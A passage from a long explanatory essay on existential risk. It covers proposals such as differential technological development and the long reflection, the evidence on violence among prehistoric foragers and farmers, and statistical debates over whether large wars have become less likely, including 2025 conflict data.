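Tabarrok adds that a government with the power to solve a problem may not solve it. Most states could tax pollution within their borders, but many subsidise fossil fuels instead. A world government would face similar pressure from interest groups, and no other government could correct its mistakes.

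Tabarrok treats the panopticon as more of a plan than Bostrom's paper does, but his argument applies to anyone who tries to build one. Tyranny would be a state risk, because the longer such a government lasts, the more chances someone has to capture it. If the government eliminated a hazard of 0.1% a year but had a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would replace one existential risk with another of the same size. To be worthwhile, it would have to be much less likely to become a tyranny than the world would be to destroy itself without it, and nobody can measure either risk well.

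History gives some reason to doubt that a tyranny would be permanent. The Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse* quotes Kemp's figures that the average state lasts 326 years and the largest states only 155. A world government might last longer because it would have no foreign enemies and could watch its subjects constantly. But if it collapsed, its protection would end too, and the dangerous knowledge might remain.

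Tabarrok is more sympathetic to limited measures. He thinks treaties and monitoring have restrained the spread of nuclear weapons, and similar policing might restrain the most obvious dangers without a global state. Bostrom's type 1 vulnerability may require stopping every attacker, which this policing would not do, but it carries much less risk of tyranny.

### Developing protection first

Governments and researchers can also try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach called *differential technological development*. Bostrom, who proposed the principle in 2002, points out that it could help even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, because if a defence arrives before the weapon, there is no period when people are unprotected.

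In biotechnology, for example, Bostrom advises people to think twice before speeding up work on better DNA synthesis machines, because they would make it easier to build a pathogen. He would speed up work on systems that detect disease outbreaks early, because these mostly help defenders.

The practical difficulty is the dual-use problem that Walker raised. Tabarrok notes that research on making vaccines cheaply may also make pathogens easier to produce. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful technologies can never be separated. Nielsen gives the example of scientists who accidentally made mousepox much more lethal, raising fears that someone could do the same to smallpox.

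Rules can also hold back peaceful uses of a technology more than dangerous ones. Lasers could make it cheaper to enrich uranium for either power stations or bombs. Tabarrok argues that if governments banned the method, companies like GE and Hitachi would obey, while North Korea might not.

Tabarrok prefers faster progress on a broad front. He thinks almost every black ball has at least one antidote, and that drawing many balls at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. The benefit may be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, one of them black and another its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50% chance of coming first. If they draw ten at a time, both balls have a 9% chance of coming in the same handful, so the chance of having the antidote in time rises to about 54.5%. Even this gain assumes people can use the antidote as soon as they discover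 it, whereas a vaccine takes time to make and distribute.

His argument for speed is better. If the antidote comes later than the danger, faster progress shortens the dangerous period in between. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar point about passing quickly through risky stages. But speed helps only if an antidote exists. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", instructions simple and cheap enough to let an ordinary person cause a catastrophe. Some might work against any plausible defence, and then the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

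Nielsen is optimistic because people have become safer over the past four centuries even as technology has given individuals more power. Like Pinker, he credits norms and institutions, and he asks where they still provide too little safety. Markets provide safety well when the danger is immediate and visible to customers. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft.

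Institutions do worse when the damage is slow and shared. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were safer in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. Countries then had to agree to replace CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, supported the change after more than a decade of work on substitutes. The protocol was a great success, but the case was unusually easy because a replacement was available and the biggest company expected to profit from it.

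Nielsen calls his approach "coceleration", which means accelerating safety together with new capabilities. He wants a civilisation to achieve differential development "while preserving liberal values", which would rule out anything like the panopticon. He considers taxing dangerous technology but admits the rate would be hard to set. Even for carbon dioxide, estimates of the damage ranged from less than $10 to more than $200 a tonne across three American presidencies.

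Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea in 2023 called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He wants to speed up defences that don't give anyone central control, such as air filtration, better vaccines and secure software. These would protect people from some of Bostrom's type 1 dangers without a global police force. They would do less against type 2a dangers, in which a government has strong reasons to attack and the resources to overcome its victim's defences. Buterin also accepts that defence may not be enough against superintelligence. In 2025, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's large-scale computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if the danger became urgent.

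### Ord's long reflection

Even a well-protected humanity would have to decide whether to transform itself. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that we first reach "existential security", meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. A *long reflection* would follow, in which people would think and argue, perhaps for centuries, about what kind of future is best. Ordinary life and much other progress would continue, but people would avoid irreversible changes until they had some confidence in the answer.

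Reaching existential security before the long reflection would make the reflection much safer. If existential security reduced the hazard to 1 in 870,000 a year, a thousand years of reflection would carry a risk of about 0.1%, compared with 63% if the hazard were 0.1% a year. Ord's plan therefore avoids much of the objection to halting technology, provided people can reach safety without first making the irreversible changes they want to think about.

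The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would itself cause stagnation. He argued that large changes usually come from many small decisions and can be too hard to reverse after a few decades. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a strong world government with control over much of ordinary life. People who had grown up under its rules might never agree to end them, which would make the reflection the permanent stagnation that Ord wants to avoid.

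Ord can reply that society would need to forbid only a few steps, such as creating superintelligence or replacing humanity with a new species, and that moral opinion could help prevent them, as it has with human cloning. But forbidding a few steps would not prevent gradual change. Hoel worries about the choices of individual parents, which might transform humanity before the reflection ended. Preventing those choices would require much of the power that Hanson and Tabarrok fear.

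## How violent human societies were before states

Pinker and Kemp disagree about how violent people were before states existed. If people without a government usually killed each other at high rates, Pinker has good reason to credit states with making them safer. If they rarely did, Kemp may be right that much of the violence began with rulers. The answer also affects the case for changing people's biology, because a species that has always killed at about the same rate would probably need more than new laws to stop.

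The evidence comes from old skeletons and from ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies). Both are hard to interpret. Our World in Data's *Data review* notes that usually neither shows whether a killer belonged to the victim's own group, so researchers often can't tell a homicide from a death in war.

### Two measures of violence

Some researchers report the share of all deaths that violence causes. Others report the number of violent deaths per 100,000 people a year. The two are related by

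share of deaths = violent death rate / total death rate.

In a population of stable size, the total death rate is roughly 1 divided by life expectancy. The table compares two imaginary societies.

| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 30 years | 80 years |
| All deaths per 100,000 people a year | 3,333 | 1,250 |
| Share of deaths caused by violence | 5% | 8% |
| Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year | 167 | 100 |

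The yearly rate of violent death is higher in A, but violence accounts for a larger share of deaths in B because disease kills fewer people there first. A newborn in B is therefore more likely to die by violence eventually.

Thomson and Halstead, in *Violence Before Agriculture*, prefer the yearly rate for this reason. To convert violence's share of deaths into a yearly rate, they assume that about 3,000 of every 100,000 hunter-gatherers died each year from all causes, which is typical of the few groups with good records. If violence caused 15% of deaths, then about 450 of every 100,000 people died violently each year. A share of 2% gives about 60.

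### The case for a violent past

In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley argued that many anthropologists had ignored clear evidence of war before states. In one of his samples, only 12 of 90 societies fought rarely or never. According to Ferguson's *Pinker's List* (2013), Keeley estimated from nine archaeological cases that war had probably caused between 7% and 40% of prehistoric deaths.

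The economist Samuel Bowles made a more systematic attempt in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009). He reviewed 34 sources and excluded 14 as unrepresentative, unreliable or inadequate, which left 15 archaeological estimates and eight ethnographic ones. On average, war caused 14% of adult deaths, ranging from zero at a group of cemeteries in Niger to 46% at a cemetery in Nubia. Bowles counted any attack by a coalition on a member of another group as war, so two men ambushing an outsider would count.

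He wanted to know whether war had killed enough people to affect human evolution. In his model, groups with more members willing to take risks for the others tend to win, so self-sacrifice can spread even though it puts the individual at a disadvantage. He found that 14% was easily enough. If he is right, hostility to outsiders and generosity within the group may have evolved together, which gives some support to Fukuyama's worry that people could not lose one without the other.

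Pinker combined Keeley's and Bowles's archaeological cases into a list of 21, in which violence caused an average of 15% of deaths. For more recent societies, he gave averages of 14% for hunter-gatherers and 24.5% for groups that also farmed. These became the standard figures among non-specialists.

### Ferguson's criticism of the list

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson checked each of the 21 cases and rejected seven. Three were duplicates, with the same skeletons listed under two names or in two surveys. The cemeteries in Niger contained about 200 people, none with signs of a violent death. Three other sites had only one clear victim each, and a single killing is not evidence of war. At Sarai Nahar Rai in India, for example, the 30% figure came from three skeletons with small stone blades in or beside them. Only one blade had lodged in bone. The others might have been grave offerings or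 kitchen waste, since the mourners had filled the graves with earth from hearths.

These deletions raise the average to about 17% or 18%, because six of the seven deleted entries were below 15%. Ferguson's better argument is that the remaining sites are known for violence and aren't typical, so their average overstates how violent the past was. The highest figure, 60%, comes from Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers massacred hundreds of villagers in the fourteenth century. Further south on the Great Plains, only one of 173 skeletons from before 500 CE shows signs of a violent death, but Pinker's list omits them.

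On the other hand, many violent deaths leave no mark on the skeleton. *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki, 2024) cites a study of people who died in wars between American troops and Native Americans, in which only about one arrow in three had damaged bone. Later evidence has also weakened Ferguson's doubts about the Nubian cemetery, Jebel Sahaba. He cited a count of only four violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons and called for a new examination. One published in 2021 found injuries, some of them healed, on 41 of at least 61 people. Jebel Sahaba is therefore good evidence of repeated attacks more than 13,000 years ago.

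We have very little other evidence from that period. Most older African sites have yielded only teeth or bone fragments. Thomson and Halstead's sample contains 13,732 skeletons from before farming, but only 154 are more than 14,000 years old. Their estimate of violence in the Palaeolithic (the Old Stone Age) is high almost entirely because of Jebel Sahaba. We know almost nothing about how often people killed each other during most of our species' existence.

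### Separating foragers from farmers

The victims at Crow Creek were farmers, as were many of the people in Keeley's and Pinker's samples of recent societies. Everyone lived by hunting and gathering for about 96% of human history, so farming villages are a poor guide to most of that history. Thomson and Halstead, who did their research for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, tried to separate hunter-gatherers from farmers. They started with 49 societies that the anthropologist Christopher Boehm considered the best models for life before farming, and found usable figures for eight.

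| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Small-scale farmers, median | 595 |
| Hunter-gatherers, median | 124 |
| World in the twentieth century | about 75 |

Thomson and Halstead conclude that Pinker's 15% is much too high for people before farming, since the forager median corresponds to about 4%. They agree with him that the twentieth century was less deadly, despite its wars and genocides, and they put the early twenty-first century far lower still. Pinker reviewed the work and expected it to become the standard reference, though he didn't accept all of its conclusions.

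The difference in violence between foragers and people in the twentieth century is smaller than death rates suggest, because modern medicine saves many people who would once have died of their wounds. Thomson and Halstead think it is not obvious that foragers attacked each other more often. The forager figures are also uncertain. The ethnographer of the Murngin in Australia counted 100 deaths in war over 20 years, felt sure he had missed some, and doubled the number. The figure for the Hadza of Tanzania leaves out killings by neighbouring peoples.

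The gap in violence between foragers and farmers is large enough to remain even if the figures are quite inaccurate, and there are plausible reasons for it. Mobile foragers store little food and can walk away from a quarrel. Farmers have fields and granaries that are worth attacking, and they may starve if they abandon them. Kemp blames similar conditions, which he calls lootable resources and caged land, for the rise of Goliaths. But the farmers in the table had no state, and Hobbes's description of life without a ruler seems to fit them fairly well. That supports Pinker, while Kemp has the stronger case on foragers.

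At a rate of 124 violent deaths per 100,000 people per year, a band of 30 people would have one violent death about every 27 years. An anthropologist who lived with the band for three years would have roughly an 11% chance of being there when someone was killed. Anthropologists could therefore honestly report that a society was peaceful even if its yearly rate of violent death was higher than the world's in the twentieth century, including both world wars.

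### How much of the killing was war

In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) examined what kind of violence foragers committed. They recorded every killing described in the main early ethnographies of 21 mobile societies, taken from a standard anthropological sample. They found 148 lethal events, 69 of them among the Tiwi of northern Australia. Where the sources were clear about who was involved, 55% of the events had one killer and one victim. In 85% of all events, killer and victim belonged to the same society. Men fought over a particular woman, avenged a relative or quarrelled over insults and stolen honey. In ten of the 21 societies, the ethnographies described no killing by more than one person.

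Fry and Söderberg conclude that these societies were "not particularly warlike". They say this is to be expected because bands are small, people have relatives in neighbouring groups, and nobody has the authority to order anyone else to fight.

Their method doesn't measure how dangerous life was. They didn't record the size of each population or the period over which the killings took place, so nobody can calculate a killing rate from their data. A society in which every killing arose from a private quarrel could still be very violent.

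Glowacki's main objection is that Fry and Söderberg's method counts unreported war deaths as zero, even when an ethnography describes raids. They recorded no war deaths for the Kaska of north-western Canada or the Andaman Islanders. Yet the book on the Kaska describes warriors scalping their victims and taking women captive, and the one on the Andaman Islanders describes raiders attacking sleeping camps at dawn. The objection is persuasive, especially since some of these books are short and several describe a way of life that had ended before the author arrived.

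In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, a reply to the study, Bowles (2013) notes that all of the societies in it lived under at least the formal authority of a state, which would have tried to suppress fighting between groups. The sample also excludes foragers who settled beside rich fishing grounds, and settled foragers often fought wars. Critics had objected that some of Bowles's own cases involved conflicts with outsiders who were not foragers, such as settlers. He replied that removing the two affected cases lowers his average only from 14% to 13%.

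By Glowacki's count, 34% of Fry and Söderberg's killings were between groups, or 43% counting 13 doubtful cases that they left out. War in this sense was therefore common among foragers, but it did not account for most killings. The dispute continued in 2025, when Glowacki published *Robust evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers participated in war* as a comment on a new article by Fry. It is partly about definitions, since Fry and Söderberg treat many revenge killings as feuds or homicides, while Bowles and Glowacki count them as war whenever a group attacks an outsider.

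Foragers also put a lot of effort into peace. In the Andaman Islands, enemies ended a feud by meeting to dance, weep together and exchange weapons. Among the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, each side shot blunted arrows at the other, and then they resumed friendly relations. People in southern Africa began trading ostrich eggshell beads across more than 3,000 kilometres about 50,000 years ago.

### What our ancestry predicts

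Another approach is to infer how violent early humans were from related species. *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez Reyes, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) estimated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species in 1,024 kinds of mammal. Closely related species tend to have similar shares, so the paper used the mammalian family tree to predict the share for the first humans. The predicted share was about 2%, which is high for a mammal but normal for a primate.

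They then compared this with more than 600 human populations. The share was close to 2% in the Palaeolithic samples, rose to between 15% and 30% in some samples from 3,000 to 500 years ago, and has since fallen. In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson welcomed the low early figure as a correction to the usual 15% to 25%. Thomson and Halstead think the true share before farming was well above 2%, perhaps because human fights are unusually likely to kill someone.

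The 2% prediction describes the level of lethal violence humans started from, not a level fixed by our genes. Later changes were too large and too fast for genetic evolution to be a likely explanation. José María Gómez told Popular Science, in *How Humans Evolved To Hurt Each Other*, that people can change the level of violence by changing their social environment.

Glowacki concludes that we can't infer much about early humans from our two closest relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos. The two species are equally related to us and separated from each other only about two million years ago. Chimpanzees raid neighbouring communities and sometimes wipe them out. Nobody has reported bonobos killing members of another group, although male bonobos fight each other more often than male chimpanzees do.

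### Violence after farming began

Two large studies of skeletons, both published in 2023, give evidence about the period between foraging and modern states. In *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*, Linda Fibiger and colleagues examined evidence from more than 2,300 people who lived between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. More than one in ten had a weapon injury. Some had survived their injuries, so this is not a death rate, but it fits the view that early farmers were more violent than most foragers.

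Joerg Baten, Giacomo Benati and Arkadiusz Sołtysiak studied 3,539 skeletons from the ancient Middle East. Violent injuries were most common between 4500 and 3300 BCE, when large settlements and the first centralised societies were forming. They became rarer in the early and middle Bronze Age, as states developed, then increased again in the late Bronze Age and the Iron Age, a time of drought, collapsing kingdoms and new empires. Pinker can point to the decline and Kemp to the later increase, which suggests that having a state wasn't enough to keep people safe.

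Crowding did not always increase violence, either. Glowacki describes a study of 382 skeletons from the Nile Valley in which the earlier, sparser population had more injuries from violence than the later, denser one. The study suggests that people may have found better ways to settle disputes, such as marriages and alliances between groups.

European homicide records show the clearest long decline in violence. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected local estimates going back to the thirteenth century, many of them from coroners' and court records. In the late Middle Ages, typical rates were about 20 to 50 homicides per 100,000 people a year. By the mid-twentieth century, the rate in western Europe had fallen to about 1.

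Some of the early figures are doubtful, because historians have to guess how many people lived in a medieval town. Better medicine explains part of the fall. According to one estimate, American murder rates around 2000 would have been three to five times higher if doctors had not got better at treating wounds since 1960. But English homicide had already dropped below 2 per 100,000 by the late eighteenth century, when surgeons could do little for someone with a stab wound. So people did become less likely to kill each other, and human biology is unlikely to have changed enough in seven centuries to explain it.

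### Smaller shares in larger populations

Population size also complicates comparisons between bands and states. In a 2017 study, Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt compared war deaths in chimpanzee communities, small human societies and the countries that fought in the world wars. They found that larger populations lost more people but a smaller share of their members. Another 2017 study, by Rahul Oka and colleagues, found a similar pattern in the size of fighting forces.

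A simple formula describes the effect. Let *P* be the population and *W* the number of people who go to war, with

W = k × Pᵃ,

where *a* is less than 1. Then *W* rises with *P*, but more slowly. Suppose that *a* is 0.75 and that a band of 100 people sends 30 to fight. A society of a million would send 30,000, or 3%, and one of 100 million would send about 950,000, or slightly under 1%. The formula is the same for all of them, so the lower share needn't mean that people in the larger society are more peaceful. Oka and colleagues, in a passage that Vridar quotes in *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (2019), suggest that it may just reflect numbers and logistics. A country of 100 million can't easily feed and move an army of 30 million.

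This is a good objection to reading Pinker's graphs as evidence that human character has changed. People in large societies are still less likely to die in a war, and the objection doesn't affect Eisner's figures, which come from homicide. But a falling share of people killed in war is little reassurance about the survival of the species if the largest wars keep growing, and whether they will depends on modern states and their weapons.

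### Quick tempers and careful plans

In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the anthropologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes reactive aggression, an emotional response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned and usually calm. He thinks people misunderstand each other when they argue about human violence because they treat it as one thing. Humans have very little reactive aggression compared with chimpanzees. For example, hundreds of strangers can sit on an aeroplane for hours without a fight. But people are very good at proactive aggression, especially when a group can attack a victim who has little chance of fighting back.

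Wrangham proposes that early humans used planned violence against violent men. Once people could conspire, they could kill a bully in their own band at little risk to themselves. Over thousands of generations, this would have favoured people who kept their tempers. The theory is speculative, because executions rarely leave traces that archaeologists can recognise, but it explains how humans can be gentle in daily life and also capable of genocide.

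The distinction between impulsive and planned violence weakens one hopeful inference from the decline of homicide in Europe, that people have also become less willing to plan mass killing. Much medieval homicide seems to have begun with men insulting each other, often when drunk and carrying knives. Courts and changing manners could greatly reduce such killings. But making a pathogen or planning a nuclear strike takes months of patient work, and a society could almost eliminate fatal brawls without becoming any less willing to do either.

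One advantage of planned aggression is that planners consider the consequences. Wrangham argues that people can live at peace for long periods if nobody expects to attack with impunity. This supports using deterrence and policing, at least against planners who want to survive.

### How much human nature fixes

Among the foragers in Thomson and Halstead's sample, yearly rates of violent death range from 6.6 to 330 per 100,000. Some of this fifty-fold difference is error, and a single bad year can sharply raise a small society's rate. But European homicide fell by a similar factor without any deliberate change to people's biology, so human nature doesn't fix a rate of killing. It seems to give people the ability both to organise attacks and to make peace with enemies, and their circumstances strongly affect which they do.

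Researchers who think war is very old don't necessarily think it is inevitable. Glowacki thinks that both attacks on other groups and cooperation between groups go back at least to the beginnings of our species. Several of the best-known proponents of the view that war is ancient, including Pinker and Wrangham, expect institutions to reduce it.

This only partly weakens the arguments of Walker and of Persson and Savulescu. They can accept that institutions make people much less violent and still doubt that any institution could make them harmless enough. In the worst case of the earlier model, with a million capable people, the yearly risk was 63%. If institutions made each of those people 20 to 50 times less likely to act, matching the fall in European homicide, the yearly risk would still be between 2% and 5%.

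## Whether major war has become less likely

European homicide fell inside states, where courts and police could punish killers. No court has that power over states themselves, which own the most destructive weapons. Humanity's survival therefore depends more on whether states have become less likely to fight very large wars than on the fall in homicide.

### The long peace

In 1986, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period since 1945 a "long peace", because the United States and the Soviet Union had gone forty years without fighting each other despite many provocations. He did not mean that there had been no wars, and he listed many "protracted and devastating limited wars" from the same period, as Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm*.

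American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so the usual claim that no great powers have fought each other since 1945 is true only if China wasn't yet a great power. Correlates of War, the database that most researchers use, lists China as a major power from 1950. Pinker allows for both views by dating the peace from 1953, or perhaps from 1945.

Battle deaths also fell. In 2006, Bethany Lacina, Nils Petter Gleditsch and Bruce Russett divided the world's battle deaths by its population and found that a randomly chosen person's risk of dying in battle had declined since the Second World War. The main critics of the long peace thesis accept this but doubt it shows that the underlying chance of a very large war has changed.

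### Why a few wars dominate the record

Their doubt comes from the way the sizes of wars vary. In the 1940s, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found that they roughly follow a *power law*:

chance that a war kills at least x people = c × x^(−θ),

where *c* is a constant and θ, the tail exponent, measures how quickly larger wars become rarer. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fitted this formula to the 95 wars in the Correlates of War data that states fought with each other between 1823 and 2003. Each killed at least 1,000 people in battle. For wars with more than about 7,000 deaths, θ is 0.53. A war ten times as deadly is therefore 10^(−0.53), or about 30%, as likely. One a hundred times as deadly is still about 9% as likely.

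Most familiar quantities don't vary like this. In Clauset's example, if heights in the United States followed a power law with the same average as now, about 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. Wars ten times as deadly are about 0.3 times as likely, so they add about three times as many expected deaths as the smaller ones. The Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle, about 2,100 times as many as the median war. Averaging deaths over a period without such a war makes it look as if war has become much less deadly, even if the chance of one hasn't changed.

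### Tests that find no change

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, looked much further back, at 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 soldiers and civilians. Many of the death tolls are little better than guesses, so they repeated the analysis using random values between the lowest and highest estimates, and leaving out some of the conflicts. The tail of the death toll distribution was almost always extremely fat, with an exponent of about 0.67.

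Taken literally, an exponent below 1 means that the average war kills an infinite number of people. Cirillo and Taleb corrected for this by capping deaths at the world's population. They estimated that the true average death toll for large conflicts is about twice the recorded average, because the worst possible wars haven't happened yet.

Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average. If they happen at random, any sixty-year period has about a 52% chance of containing none, so sixty years without one is weak evidence that they have become less likely. Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the timing of large wars over the past 500 years. According to *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020), Pinker and Spagat objected that this analysis doesn't directly compare the periods before and after 1945.

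Clauset makes that comparison, counting a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars on record. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether luck could explain the difference, he kept the date of every war but drew its size at random from the whole record. He repeated this many times to simulate histories in which the chance that a war is large never changes. About 62% of these histories contained a calm at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940.

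Clauset then asked how long the peace would have to last before it counted as a break with the past. If large wars kept starting only once every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 years from 2003 for the pattern to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Even if no large war happened anywhere, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century is 43%.

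This result mainly shows how little we can learn from the record. Clauset accepts that the danger of major war may have fallen since 1945, and says only that it can't have fallen dramatically.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also used the Correlates of War data in his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, but reached a bleaker conclusion. He tested several meanings of "decline", including how often states start conflicts and how deadly their wars become. According to the Mershon Center's *What’s preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but found no other decline in two centuries. *Is War Less Deadly?* adds that his result on deadliness held for both total deaths and deaths as a share of population, though his test assumes a power law.

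Braumoeller calculated that if states fight 50 wars in a century, there is a 13% chance that at least one will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. This implies that about one war in 360 grows that large. He thinks wars grow as leaders who don't want to lose make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable at the time.

Pinker told National Geographic that some uses of force are much less likely to escalate than others. For example, the United States took far less risk by firing missiles into Sudan in 1998 than by invading Iraq in 2003. In a review of Braumoeller's book, Spagat complains that it attacks a straw man, the idea that war is steadily disappearing because people are becoming more peaceful. Pinker instead describes an uneven and reversible decline.

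### Tests that find a change

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same database as Clauset and Braumoeller but found a change. They modelled wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and looked for the year when the distribution most likely shifted. Their best estimate was 1950, when the Korean War began.

Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars since Korea have killed a quarter as many people as the wars before it. Hjort added that this shift could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. In slides from a 2022 workshop, Hjort (2022, in *The CAS Year*) reports a statistically significant change in the upper quartile, the size that a quarter of wars exceed. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 2% of the time. The size of the median war didn't change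 significantly.

Spagat and colleagues think the database makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. It includes a war from that period only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, although Europeans were conquering much of both regions.

Instead, they used a newer collection, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. Up to 1950, about 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, we would expect 82 in the next 61 years, but there were only 49. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be below 1 in 10,000. For wars with more than the median of 4,178 combat deaths, we would expect about 40, but there were 28. The chance of so few would be about 3%.

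There have been too few of the largest wars to show whether their rate has stayed the same or fallen. Ten wars up to 1950 and four afterwards killed more than 100,000 people in combat, which is 6.6 per century in both periods. Spagat and colleagues calculate that even for wars above the median size, their test would miss a 30% decline more than half the time. The evidence for a decline is stronger when they measure each war's deaths as a share of the world's population, which grew about sevenfold between 1800 and 2011.

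Better medicine might explain part of this decline, as it does with homicide. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued this. Spagat and colleagues accept her argument but point to a bias in the other direction. Counts of combat deaths leave out soldiers who died of disease, and in every American war before the Second World War, disease killed more soldiers than the enemy did.

They also offer a historical reason for a change around 1950. In Korea, each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed at terrible cost, and the war came close to going nuclear. American and Soviet leaders learned from this to keep their later conflicts limited. The explanation is plausible, but the restraint depends on leaders remembering the lesson.

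Fagan and colleagues looked for any number of changes in the pattern of war, rather than just one, and found changes in the early to middle nineteenth century, around the two world wars and around the end of the Cold War. If the pattern has shifted several times in 200 years, it could easily shift again.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Wars of ordinary size have probably become less frequent since 1950, at least relative to population. But nobody has shown that another war on the scale of the Second World War has become less likely, and by Clauset's calculation nobody could show it from the record of wars alone until late this century.

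### The wars of 2025

In figures published in June 2026, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. A conflict counts if it causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and 13 of the 65 passed 1,000. Eight of the 65 were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023.

The table breaks down the deaths, using a world population of 8.2 billion. The categories don't quite add up to the total because of rounding.

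| Type of violence in 2025 | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Battles involving at least one state | about 153,000 | 1.9 |
| Deliberate attacks on civilians | about 76,500 | 0.9 |
| Fighting between non-state groups | about 14,500 | 0.2 |
| All organised violence | about 244,600 | 3.0 |

Some reports, including DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026), describe all the deaths in the total as battle deaths. A summary of Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, makes the same mistake, although it also gives the correct figure of 153,000. The difference matters because much of the increase came from massacres in Sudan, where paramilitaries killed civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher.

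These numbers are terrible, but the rates are low by past standards. The Second World War killed about 120 of every 100,000 people a year in battle alone, more than sixty times the rate in 2025. The record number of conflicts also doesn't account for population growth. In 1950, when about 2.5 billion people were alive, 65 conflicts would have been more than three times as many per person as today.

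Clauset objects to judging trends in war by the share of the world's population killed, since doubling Canada's population wouldn't make a war in Yemen deadlier. But that share is the right measure of how close a war comes to threatening the species.

Another monitoring organisation, ACLED (2025), counted about 244,700 deaths in the year to mid-November 2025. It found that conflict had stopped rising but remained high.

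None of the eight conflicts between states set two great powers directly against each other, so the long peace in its narrow sense continues. But NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* lists fighting between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. Russia's war in Ukraine, with at least 94,700 deaths in 2025, is easily a large war by Clauset's definition.

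The rise in conflicts between states may be a worse sign than the record total. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied how battle deaths changed from year to year in wars between 1946 and 2008. Wars became very large by escalating, not just by starting violently or lasting a long time. A war was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier in the next year as to become that much less deadly.

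Very large civil wars tended to subside, while wars between states remained at risk of growing. This contrast is tentative because only 18 of the wars between states lasted more than a year. If it holds, the world has been safer partly because governments have mostly fought rebels rather than each other.

### From war to extinction

Even the worst wars left most of humanity alive. The table uses Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates, which include civilians.

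| Conflict | Deaths | World population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 202 million | 19% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 240 million | 5% |
| First World War | 15 million | 1.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Second World War | 73 million | 2.3 billion | 3% |

The Chinese figures are doubtful. Historians long based the toll of the An Lushan rebellion on tax censuses, whose counts may have fallen partly because the rebellion left fewer officials to count people. Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be a tenth of the usual estimate. The Three Kingdoms period lasted sixty years, so even if it killed 19% of humanity, a smaller share died each year than in the Second World War. No war in modern times has killed more than a few percent of humanity.

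A naive extrapolation of the power law puts the chance of human extinction through war at about 2% a century. Killing 8.2 billion people would mean about 490 times the number of battle deaths in the Second World War. With θ at 0.53, a war that deadly would be about 4% as likely as one that matched the Second World War, which Clauset's model produces about once every 161 years.

This number is not credible. The same calculation for 1820, when about a billion people were alive, gives about 7% a century, although armies with muskets and horses couldn't have killed everyone. The formula describes wars of the sizes people have fought, and doesn't account for whether a war could reach people far away. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not affect anyone in Australia.

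To estimate the existential risk from war, we need the probability of a large war, the probability that someone uses weapons that can reach nearly everyone, and the probability that those weapons kill everyone or prevent recovery. Before 1945, the second probability was zero. War may have become much rarer since then, but it could now end in extinction. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, similarly argues in a blog post about Pinker's book that everyday life has become more peaceful while the worst possible catastrophe seems to have grown.

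### Estimates for nuclear war

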